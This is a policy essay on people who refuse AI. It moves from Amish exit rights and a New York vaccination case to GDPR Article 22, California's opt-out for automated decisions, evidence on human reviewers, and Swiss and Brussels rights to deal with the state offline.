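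Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued that the right of exit (a member's real ability to leave a community and its rules) often fails to protect adults too. Her article "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) describes how girls in many traditional groups receive less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to see themselves as subordinate. As a result, the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. A woman who leaves may also lose her family, faith and home. Or she may want to stay and be treated better.

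Amish churches avoid some of these problems. Women vote on the Ordnung, and baptism comes in late adolescence, when a person can decline it. But leaving after baptism has much more serious consequences than declining it, because churches generally shun members who leave but not young people who never joined.

The justices in *Yoder* disagreed about how many people left the Amish. Burger saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members and called the state's concern for those who leave "highly speculative". Douglas cited Hostetler's finding that 30% had left one Pennsylvania church, as well as reports of up to 50% elsewhere. These figures are old and local, but they suggest that many Amish people could realistically leave and that Wisconsin had good reason to ask how they would manage afterward. They don't measure how many others wanted to leave but stayed.

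Okin's argument also has a difficulty. If a woman says she is content, an outsider may suspect, sometimes correctly, that her upbringing has left her unable to imagine any other life. But if outsiders always treat her contentment as evidence of this, nothing she says can show that she has chosen her life, and they are no longer respecting her judgment.

William Galston, a political theorist who defends the result in *Yoder*, takes a middle position. *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995) contrasts a liberalism that promotes autonomy, meaning the habit of critically examining one's own life, with one that protects diversity. Galston prefers the second because a state that requires everyone to live an examined life will put pressure on groups that value obedience or tradition. But he does not think being legally free to leave a group is enough. *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) sets out conditions for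 a meaningful right of exit. Members must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from anything like brainwashing, and have the skills to take part in another way of life.

Okin replied that these conditions, if Galston means them seriously, require much of the education for autonomy that he wanted to avoid. She is right that they are demanding, but a school can tell children how other people live, and teach them the skills to join those people, without training them to doubt their parents. Galston's list is the most useful of these proposals for judging a ban on AI because one can check each condition separately. A community that bans chatbots but lets its teenagers use a public library and talk freely with outsiders could meet the knowledge condition. A community that bans chatbots and also controls what its teenagers read and whom they talk to probably could not,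 and lifting only the AI ban would do little to fix that.

### When refusal endangers people outside

Burger also noted that parents' authority may be limited when their decisions endanger a child's health or safety, or could place significant burdens on society. A dispute over vaccination in New York has tested how far *Yoder* reaches when other people are at risk.

New York let parents refuse school vaccinations on religious grounds from 1966 until 2019, when the legislature ended the exemption after a measles outbreak. It kept the exemption for children whom a vaccine could harm. The Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026) recounts that state officials audited three Amish schools in late 2021 and found that they had admitted pupils without proof of vaccination. The health commissioner fined the schools $52,000, $46,000 and $20,000. The state can fine a school up to $2,000 for each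 day that an unvaccinated pupil attends. The commissioner called the total conservative because the state had assumed only one day's violation per pupil at two of the schools.

The parents explained their refusal in a handwritten letter with 26 signatures, reproduced in Amish America's *Lawyers Say Amish Will Leave New York If They Lose* (2026). They wrote that relying on vaccines conflicts with their trust in God, and that injecting vaccines based on fetal cell lines would be an abomination. Homeschooling would have exempted them from the rule, but they consider learning in a group a vital part of a child's spiritual development.

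The schools and several parents sued, and lost twice. In March 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, found that the threat to their religion was "not equivalent to the existential threat" in *Yoder*, as Education Week (2025) reported. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. In that case, earlier in 2025, the justices sided with parents who wanted to keep young children out of lessons using storybooks that contradicted their religion. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), which led 21 states in supporting the Amish, celebrated the December order as a victory but acknowledged that it did not decide who was right about vaccines.

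On June 30, 2026, the same three appeals judges ruled for New York again. Nearly all the pupils in these schools were unvaccinated, according to the families' own complaint, and the legislature had worried most about such clusters. City officials had traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. The families argued that they live in small, remote communities, but the judges cited outbreaks that had reached Amish communities anyway.

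The judges also explained why *Yoder* did not help the families. *Mahmoud* gives parents special protection when a law burdens their religion in the same way Wisconsin's did, by interfering with a child's religious development. New York's rule does not affect what children learn or require them to profess anything. The families replied that parents can counter a lesson at home but cannot reverse an injection. The Second Circuit answered that a heavier burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden.

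The families have since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again. Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) reports that they want a remedy only for themselves and do not ask the Court to strike down the whole law. Their lawyers say the families will leave New York if they lose. Amish America points out that this claim comes from the lawyers, and the parents wrote in their letter that they had no desire to move. In *Yoder*, Burger refused to treat relocation as an adequate answer, because forced migration of religious minorities was one of the evils the Constitution's religion clauses were meant to prevent.

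A related decision gives the families little encouragement. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the Court denied a Maine father's emergency request for a religious exemption from school vaccines. Only Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch noted that they would have granted it. The denial does not settle the Amish case, which reached the Court by an ordinary petition.

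None of these rulings concerns AI, but the appeals court's distinction could plausibly apply to it. A law requiring every school to teach with an AI tutor would resemble the laws in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* more than New York's, because a tutor shapes what children learn and could contradict their parents' faith. The argument from harm to outsiders would also be weaker, because a pupil who has never used a chatbot doesn't put strangers at risk the way an unvaccinated pupil can. Some refusals could endanger outsiders, such as a dairy farm's refusal to use an AI system that detects contaminated milk. Even then, the state should require safe milk but let the farm use human inspectors if they can do the job as well.

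### A 16-year-old asks a chatbot for help

The judges and philosophers discussed here did not have chatbots in mind, so applying their views to one takes some interpretation. Suppose a 16-year-old girl in a community that forbids AI borrows a coworker's flip phone, calls a chatbot, and asks how she could leave home and finish school. A week later she calls again about a lump in her neck that has been growing for two months and that her mother wants to leave alone.

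| Position | Her question about leaving | Her question about the lump |
|---|---|---|
| Burger | The ruling limits the state and does not bind a private company. In its spirit, the system would give basic facts and encourage her to talk to her parents | Answer, because parental authority is weaker where a child's health is in danger |
| Douglas | Find out what she wants and take it seriously | Listen to her own account and her wishes about treatment |
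| Feinberg | Help her protect her options, and warn her about steps that are hard to undo, whether she goes or stays | Answer fully, because most of her future options depend on her health |
| Kukathas | The system may answer, since her community's rules do not bind outsiders, but it should not campaign against the community | The system may answer, but outsiders should not force treatment on her |
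| Okin | Go beyond facts to where she could sleep, who would help, and how she might get better treatment if she stays | Answer, and ask whether anyone is keeping her from a doctor |
| Galston | Describe the alternatives and what they would require, without disparaging her community | Answer, because even a state that protects diversity must protect life and normal development |

None of these positions requires the chatbot to turn her away because her community forbids AI. She made the call herself, and the company that runs the chatbot has no duty to enforce the ban. Her parents could fairly complain if the chatbot started sending her messages she hadn't asked for.

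The parents might still object that a company ought to respect their wishes about their own child. That objection would carry considerable weight if the child were six, but it carries less at 16, particularly for these two questions. A girl who cannot find out how people leave does not have a meaningful right of exit, and one who waits too long to have a lump checked may suffer irreversible harm.

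The medical question is the easier one. The system should tell her that she needs to see a clinician soon about a lump that has grown for two months, and it should not guess at a diagnosis to reassure her. It could also help her explain the urgency to her mother, who may then agree to an examination, and tell her where she might be seen if her mother still refuses.

The system should first explain the law on leaving home. In most US states, parents generally decide where a child lives until she turns 18, so running away could leave her worse off than planning to move later. The system can also explain how adults finish high school. If her church baptizes young adults, the system can mention that the consequences of leaving are usually less severe before baptism than after. It should ask whether she is safe at home, without assuming that a strict community is abusive. If someone is hurting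 her, the system should help her reach a person who can act, such as a child-protection worker.

The system should not tell a teenager whether to leave her community. A neighbor who urges a teenager to leave affects one family, but a chatbot that gives the same advice to every teenager who asks could slowly empty a community without anyone deciding that it should. The system should still answer her factual questions honestly, including questions about what people find hard or miss after leaving.

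She also needs to know who might find out. The coworker's phone will probably keep a record of the call, and the company may store what she said. The system should tell her this before she says anything she would not want her family to learn.

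## The right to a human decision in European and Californian law

People who apply for a loan usually can't choose whether they are assessed by software, because the lender decides. Several laws now give them some say. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has restricted automated decisions about people since May 2018. California's rules take a different approach, and businesses there that already use such software must comply with them by January 1, 2027. The idea is older than modern AI, since France limited automated judgments of people in 1978.

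### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applies only if a case meets three conditions.

First, there has to be a decision about a particular person, such as a refusal to lend her money. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review takes a decision out of this category only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely passes on the software's output does not count. Third, the decision must have legal effects, such as the loss of a benefit, or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting that involves no human.

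The article does not mention AI. It applies equally to a simple points table and a neural network, as long as nobody properly reviews the result. It does not cover the synthetic voice that answers the bookkeeper's call to her insurer, unless the system behind it also decides her claim.

A company may still automate a decision that meets all three conditions if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. To base a decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

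### A ban or a right to object?

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this rule is a ban or a right that people must invoke. The word "right" suggests that a bank may automate all its decisions until somebody objects. But the data protection authorities read the article as a ban, so the bank must fit within an exception before it automates any decision, even if no customer complains. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed with the authorities in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 7, 2023. It called the rule a prohibition in principle and held that a person does not need to invoke it.

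Most of the ban's value is that it protects people who have never heard of Article 22. When an exception applies, though, people have to act for themselves, usually after the software has already decided.

A person can refuse an automated decision in advance only if the company relies on her consent. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if she can refuse without detriment, so a bank that relies on it must offer another route to people who refuse. A bank that relies on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract does not have to ask for consent. How much Article 22 protects people who refuse therefore depends on how strictly courts and regulators interpret "necessary".

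### A loan refusal, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper lives in Germany and applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank asks SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, for a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. An employee sees a low score and clicks "reject".

In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender had turned a woman down. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, the agency disclosed her score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The lender could say that a human made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that it made no decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation of the score, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

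The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. When a lender "draws strongly" on an automated score in deciding whether to make a contract, the agency that calculates the score is making an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. If the bookkeeper's bank does the same, SCHUFA's score meets all three conditions despite the bank employee's click: it counts as a decision, no human helped to calculate it, and losing the loan affects her significantly.

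The next question is whether an exception applies, which the Court left to the German judges. They seriously doubted whether the national law on scoring was a valid authorization. The scoring is unlawful if no exception applies, but if one does, the bookkeeper can generally have a human review her case.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court decided on February 27, 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a customer can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Merely providing a complex formula does not meet this standard. It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that her score would have been higher if she had not moved house twice in a year. If the company claims that the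 information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, lets a consumer ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Unlike Article 22, it does not require the processing to be the sole basis for the decision. The bookkeeper could therefore ask for a review even if the employee had spent half an hour on her file.

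None of this lets her tell the bank in advance to ignore her score. If the employee had called her, read her bank statements and sometimes approved people with scores like hers, Article 22 would probably not have applied, although her score could still have decided the outcome. The Court did not specify how much weight a bank can give a score before Article 22 applies.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

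The European Commission wants to loosen parts of the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a November 19, 2025 package of changes to EU technology law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Commission's version of Article 22 no longer refers to a right. It allows a significant decision to be fully automated, but only under one of the existing exceptions.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, object that the Commission's proposal moves away from a general ban with limited exceptions. They are right about the tone, but a rule that permits automated decisions only in three situations still forbids them in all others. The larger change is to the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the company could reach the same goal by effective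 and less intrusive means. A refuser can therefore argue that a bank does not need software to decide, because a clerk could do it. The Commission's text would defeat that argument by making the exception available even if a human could make the decision.

The proposal must now pass the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The GDPR changes listed in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June 11, also include none to Article 22.

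The relief may have been premature. The Council of the EU's June 22 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to restore the language of a right, but its preamble still states that a company is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one. The bank would then be comparing one piece of software with another, while the refuser wants it to compare software with a clerk.

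Two other parts of the package affect people who refuse AI. People get the explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* through an access request, and the Commission would let companies reject such requests when someone abuses them for purposes other than data protection. A company might try to use this against a customer who wants the information for a dispute over a loan. The June draft's examples of abuse, however, are people who try to provoke a refusal so that they can claim compensation, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

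The second part concerns training data. The Commission proposed an article on AI development that included an unconditional right to object to the use of one's personal data. The Council's presidency dropped the article from an earlier draft and later explained, in June, that the safeguards mostly repeated existing duties. But the unconditional right would have been new for someone who refuses AI, because the GDPR's ordinary right to object requires her to give grounds relating to her particular situation, and a company with compelling reasons can override her objection.

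The member states settled their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) ("More AI training, less data protection") reports that the position would allow companies to train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl expects the Parliament to agree on its position in February, after which the two institutions will negotiate. Article 22 remains unchanged until they finish.

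### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU has already delayed part of its AI Act, a separate law that classifies AI systems by risk. The main duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. On May 7, the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to set later, fixed dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as credit and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

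From the first of those dates, a deployer will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps a human to make them. Anyone harmed by such a decision can also demand an explanation of the part the system played. These duties cover more cases than Article 22 because they apply even when the software does not decide alone. But the bank may still use AI to help assess the bookkeeper even if she objects, although she will learn that it did, and perhaps how.

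### How Britain loosened its rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

For most automated decisions, a British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions and can rely on almost any ordinary lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. In other cases the company must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and, if she asks, provide human intervention and a way to contest it.

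Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved, which should make rubber-stamping harder to defend. But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. If the bookkeeper moved to Leeds and applied for the same loan, her bank could automate the refusal without getting her consent or showing that automation was necessary. She would keep the right to complain to a human, but lose the ban that protected her even when she didn't know she had grounds to complain.

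### California's opt-out

California, by contrast, lets businesses automate decisions unless the person objects. The state's privacy agency completed its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care.

Before using the technology on someone, the business must give her a notice that explains in plain language what the technology is for, how it works, and what will happen if she opts out. The notice must also say that the business may not retaliate against her. She can then opt out and have the business decide in another way. This opt-out is the closest any of these laws comes to letting someone refuse in advance, and the notice makes her much more likely to know about it.

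The exceptions remove much of this right. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who understands the software's output, considers what the person submits and has the authority to overturn the decision. A business can therefore avoid running a separate process for people who refuse by using the software to assess everyone first and having staff handle the appeals. Another exception covers hiring and admissions when the business uses the software only to assess how well someone would perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The bookkeeper's job application could easily fall under this exception.

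California's rules might not cover a bank's lending decision at all. Lending is on the state's list of significant decisions, but the state's privacy law does not apply to personal information that financial companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a bank knows about an applicant.

California's definition of human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyze it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If an employee meets these requirements, the technology has not replaced human decision-making, and the business does not have to provide the notice or the opt-out.

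| Rule | Can she refuse beforehand? | What can she get afterward? | What if AI only advises a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only where the company relies on her consent | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and contest the decision, an explanation | Usually outside the rule, unless the human draws strongly on an automated score |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Mostly no | Information, human intervention, a chance to contest | Outside the rule if the human's part is meaningful |
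| California, by January 2027 | Yes, unless an exception applies | An explanation, and an appeal if the business chose that exception | Outside the rule if the human analyzes the output and can change the decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | An explanation of the AI's role | Notice and explanation still apply |

### How many people use an opt-out

No regulator appears to publish a count of how many people ask for a human decision. Figures from other opt-outs vary widely.

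Since about 2010, an icon on many online advertisements has let Americans opt out of ads based on their browsing. Johnson, Shriver and Du, in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), found that users who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of US ad impressions. When Australia created an electronic health record for every resident who did not object by January 31, 2019, about 2.5 million people, or 9.9%, opted out. Australians could opt out with one request after months of national debate, whereas Americans had to notice a small icon and understand what it did.

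Asking people directly makes a larger difference. In 2021, Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. A year later, the analytics firm Flurry found that about a quarter of users worldwide had agreed. The icon had let people refuse roughly the same kind of tracking, so its tiny opt-out rate mostly reflected how the choice was presented. A low opt-out rate in California in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that people are happy for software to judge them.

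The same figures allow a rough estimate of what a human alternative would cost. A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and a human decision takes 20 minutes. If 0.23% of applicants opted out, staff would spend about 77 hours a year on them. At 9.9%, they would spend 3,300 hours, which is about two full-time jobs. If three quarters of applicants asked for a human, the lender would need about 15 people. Cost is therefore a serious objection to human alternatives only if many people opt out.

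### Do human reviewers change anything?

All of these laws rely on a human who is willing to overrule the software. In several public systems, that rarely happened.

In 2014, Polish job centers began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the result, and *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff disagreed in 3.2% of cases with a program that rates inmates' risk of reoffending, according to a 2021 investigation by the newspaper La Vanguardia. The Eticas Foundation's 2022 audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the danger to women who report domestic violence, found that officers kept the automatic rating 95% of the time.

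These rates do not prove that the reviewers were careless, because a diligent reviewer will nearly always agree with a program that is nearly always right. A more informative test is whether people overrule the software when it is wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study this. Workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and the fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared the scores shown with the correct ones. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit the case.

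Experiments also give some reason to doubt that people simply trust machines too much. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third made up of civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second study, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. The civil servants, tested shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit-fraud checks, did not show this pattern.

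Better software may make human review worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI. Most of these studies predate the current generation of AI, which is far more capable and can write a persuasive justification for its recommendation. I expect both changes to make reviewers more deferential, although no one has clearly measured either effect yet.

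The AI Act addresses this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this will be enough. The duty falls on the provider that designs the system, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where the provider does not control other causes, such as motivation and the organization of work. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on the software requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many loans and job applications nobody ever finds out.

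Appeals look more promising, at least for those who make them. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older Americans, insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. The health policy organization KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and that 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of automation, because staff as well as software made the original decisions and people presumably appeal their strongest cases. They do show that human review can change many outcomes, but that most people never ask for it. The low appeal rate should worry Californians, who lose the right to opt out if a business offers an appeal instead.

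### Is a human decision worth having?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that there is no general case for this right. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) deals mainly with decisions by the state and tests four possible justifications for the right.

The first argument for a right to a human decision is accuracy, but Huq replies that a well-built program can make fewer mistakes than officials do. The second is that people have an interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it. But officials often decide without meeting anyone, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. The third is that a machine treats people as members of a group rather than as individuals, though human judgment also depends on generalizing from similar cases. The fourth is that automated decisions harm society more widely, for example by entrenching racial inequality, but human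 decisions can do this too. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a person could enforce in court, and thinks this would usually deal better with concerns about discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

Much of this is persuasive. An applicant who most wants a correct answer may be better off with tested software than with a tired loan officer, and the evidence on reviewers suggests that a badly designed human check adds little.

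But people can want more from a decision than accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should also be subject to judgment. A juror could one day be a defendant and a loan officer may need a mortgage, but a program can't be in either position, however accurate it is. A human decision-maker can also take responsibility for a refusal and make an unplanned exception. And someone who refuses AI for reasons of conscience, because she thinks developers built it on stolen work, would still object to it after learning that it is well calibrated.

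Huq's argument works better against banning automated decisions than against letting people choose. If the bookkeeper prefers a clerk who makes slightly more mistakes, other applicants can still have the software, and she bears much of the risk herself. The choice is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. If a parole board ignores an accurate risk score at a prisoner's request, future victims bear the consequences, so the state has good reason to refuse.

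### How much of a refusal these laws honor

These laws protect people from having important decisions about them made by software alone. This protection is known in the medical debate as the weak right to refuse. None of the laws gives a general right to a decision made without any use of AI. They encourage real review by an informed employee, but Article 22 and California's opt-out no longer apply to a decision reviewed in this way. A proposed right in Zurich not to be judged by a machine shows that some people want stronger protection.

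The bookkeeper can therefore get her loan and still not get what she asked for. A clerk might reconsider her application, listen to her explanation about the two house moves and approve the loan, but with her score on the screen and perhaps a language model's summary of her file next to it. The law has worked if she objected to an unfair result, but not if she objected to having AI assess her at all.

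A lender could partly accommodate her while keeping its software. When an applicant asks for a human decision, the reviewer could read the file and record a provisional judgment before seeing any score or AI summary, and then have to explain any change to that judgment. Because lenders also have a duty to check whether borrowers can repay, a bank could fairly insist on seeing the score at the end. This would cost little more than an ordinary review, and it would show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the software's output. Regulators could require it now for reviews under Article 22, which already requires human intervention, and the guidelines already rule out token gestures.

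## The right to deal with the state offline in Switzerland and Brussels

Article 22 of the GDPR limits how an office may make decisions about people, but it does not guarantee that they can reach that office without a computer. If people can apply for a parking permit only on a website, someone who avoids AI has to go online before any decision is made. Since 2023, two Swiss cantons have adopted a constitutional right to an "offline life" and a third has rejected one. A Brussels law requires public authorities to keep serving people who stay offline, and Belgium's Constitutional Court has ruled on how far authorities can depart from that requirement. These are positive rights because they require the state to pay for staff and premises.

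| Text | What it offers people who stay offline | Stated exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, Article 21A | "The right to an offline life" | None | Adopted 2023 |
| Neuchâtel, Article 10a | "The right to an offline life" | None | Adopted 2024 |
| Zurich initiative | "A right to an offline life" and a right "not to be judged by a machine" | None | Rejected 2025 |
| Zurich counter-proposal | A right to use state services by analog means | The law may provide exceptions | Rejected 2025 |
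| Brussels, Article 13 | A counter, a telephone service and contact by post | Equivalent alternatives; procedures people carry out for work | Upheld 2025, under conditions |

### What Geneva and Neuchâtel adopted

Each Swiss canton has its own constitution, and its voters decide on any change. In Geneva, center-right politicians began collecting signatures in 2020 for a right to "digital integrity". They abandoned the signature drive during the pandemic and took the idea to the cantonal parliament. Their version was a single sentence, and the government proposed adding a list of what digital integrity includes. The resulting article, which appears in Zuber-Roy and Vanek's *Rapport de la commission des Droits de l'Homme* (2022), covers an offline life, protection against abusive processing of personal data, security in the digital space and the right to be forgotten. About 94% of voters approved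 it in June 2023.

The drafters meant something less ambitious by "offline life" than the phrase suggests. Zuber-Roy's *Rapport de la commission des Droits de l'Homme* (2022) records how Nicolas Fournier, a senior Geneva official, explained it to a parliamentary committee. He said people should be able to disconnect temporarily and use public services by another route, and that the government did not want to revolutionize how the state works. Someone who refuses AI wants to disconnect for longer, but she would still benefit from the other route. A Socialist member of the committee illustrated the need for one by describing people he had worked with, who could complete official procedures only if they owned a mobile phone or could print documents at home.

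Neuchâtel borrowed most of Geneva's wording. The Socialist group's original proposal also included a right not to be monitored, measured or analyzed, but the legislative committee dropped it. In the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Rapport de la commission législative au Grand Conseil* (2024), the committee explains that an offline life means both that public employees should not face abusive demands outside working hours and that residents should be free to ignore online administration and have access to human contact. On November 24, 2024, voters approved the article by 40,817 to 3,789 (91.51%) on a turnout of 28.74%, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024).

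If a Neuchâtel office closed its counter and used an AI voice to answer every call, a resident could argue that this is not enough, because the committee's explanation mentions human contact. In Geneva her case would be weaker, because Fournier spoke only of a different route. Both cantons' constitutions contain only the short phrase, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the explanations.

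Both rights bind the state, not private companies. Cantons have little power over relations between private parties, which are mostly a federal matter. Coralie Pasche, a government lawyer, told the Geneva committee that Switzerland's highest court had recognized only one fundamental right, equal pay for women and men, as applying directly between private parties. In either canton, the bookkeeper's insurer could therefore replace its clerks with a synthetic voice without violating her right to an offline life.

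### Why Zurich's government and parliament objected

The Pirate Party's Zurich initiative went further. It called for six rights: to be forgotten, to live offline, to information security, not to be judged by a machine, not to be "monitored, measured and analyzed", and not to have data about one's digital life used without consent. The right not to be judged by a machine makes the initiative especially relevant to people who refuse AI. With that right included, the initiative would have covered what happens to an application after someone submits it, as well as how they submit it.

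The cantonal government asked parliament to reject it, partly because the administration would have to pay for a parallel structure for people who stay offline, according to the Kantonsrat Zürich's committee report, *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden vom 11. April 2025* (2025). The government expected considerable extra spending, both from guaranteeing several channels and from limiting automation inside the administration, but said it could not reliably estimate the amount until someone had worked out the measures in detail.

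The government also argued that the initiative would raise false hopes, since a canton cannot regulate how companies treat their customers. This is correct, but the same limit applies in Geneva and Neuchâtel. It is a good reason to make clear that the right binds only the state, but it doesn't show that residents should have no such right.

The objection to the absolute wording is stronger. Read literally, a right not to be measured would rule out speed cameras, and a right not to be judged by a machine might cover a program that calculates a late fee. Supporters could answer that the initiative was submitted as a general proposal, so lawmakers would still have had to draft the articles and could have added sensible limits. But voters would then have approved a right without knowing its limits.

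A committee majority of 8 to 7 tried to keep the idea but soften the wording. Its counter-proposal allowed exceptions set by law to the right to use services by analog means. It also replaced the right not to be judged by a machine with a rule that a human should normally make decisions restricting fundamental rights, and that an algorithm should not make them alone. This is a weak right to refuse, like the one in Article 22, and "normally" weakens it further. The minority, from two right-wing parties, thought that even this version would create expectations the canton could not meet.

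Parliament voted 170 to 5 against the initiative and 100 to 75 for the counter-proposal, while the government opposed both. On November 30, 2025, 74.61% of voters rejected the initiative and 55.63% rejected the counter-proposal, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). When asked which they would prefer if both passed, 72.06% chose the counter-proposal.

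We cannot tell from these figures why people voted as they did. Both proposals combined the offline right with limits on automated decisions and monitoring, so someone who wanted only a counter at the town hall could not vote for that alone. Political support also differed between cantons. Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* reports that the parties in Geneva and Neuchâtel were almost unanimously in favor. In Zurich, nearly the whole parliament opposed the initiative. The Zurich result is therefore weak evidence about whether residents want offline services. It does show that success in one canton is a poor guide to another, since the committee had assumed the initiative stood a chance in Zurich because Geneva had accepted something similar.

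### What Brussels authorities have to keep open

The Brussels law, passed in early 2024, is much more specific. It allows all Brussels authorities to move their services online but requires them to keep a physical reception, a telephone service and contact by post for every user. An early draft would have let an office choose between the counter and the telephone. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, questioned whether that would keep services accessible, because some people have no telephone. The legislators then changed "and/or" to "and", which made both compulsory.

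Two exceptions still worried a group of 16 associations and trade unions, including organizations for literacy, disabled people, older people and people in poverty. The first let an authority replace the three channels with other measures that gave users at least an equivalent level of service. An office might offer video calls instead of its counter, for instance. The second exempted an authority from certain requirements if they imposed a "disproportionate burden", so an office might close its counter and cite a tight budget.

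On September 25, 2025, the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge, but only because it read the law as ruling out both maneuvers. The judges hold in the German version of the judgment, the Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheid Nr. 126/2025* (2025), that any replacement must be at least equivalent to each of the three channels and must be non-digital, so a video call would not qualify. The Brussels governments had suggested mobile services, local drop-in sessions and partnerships with other authorities as replacements.

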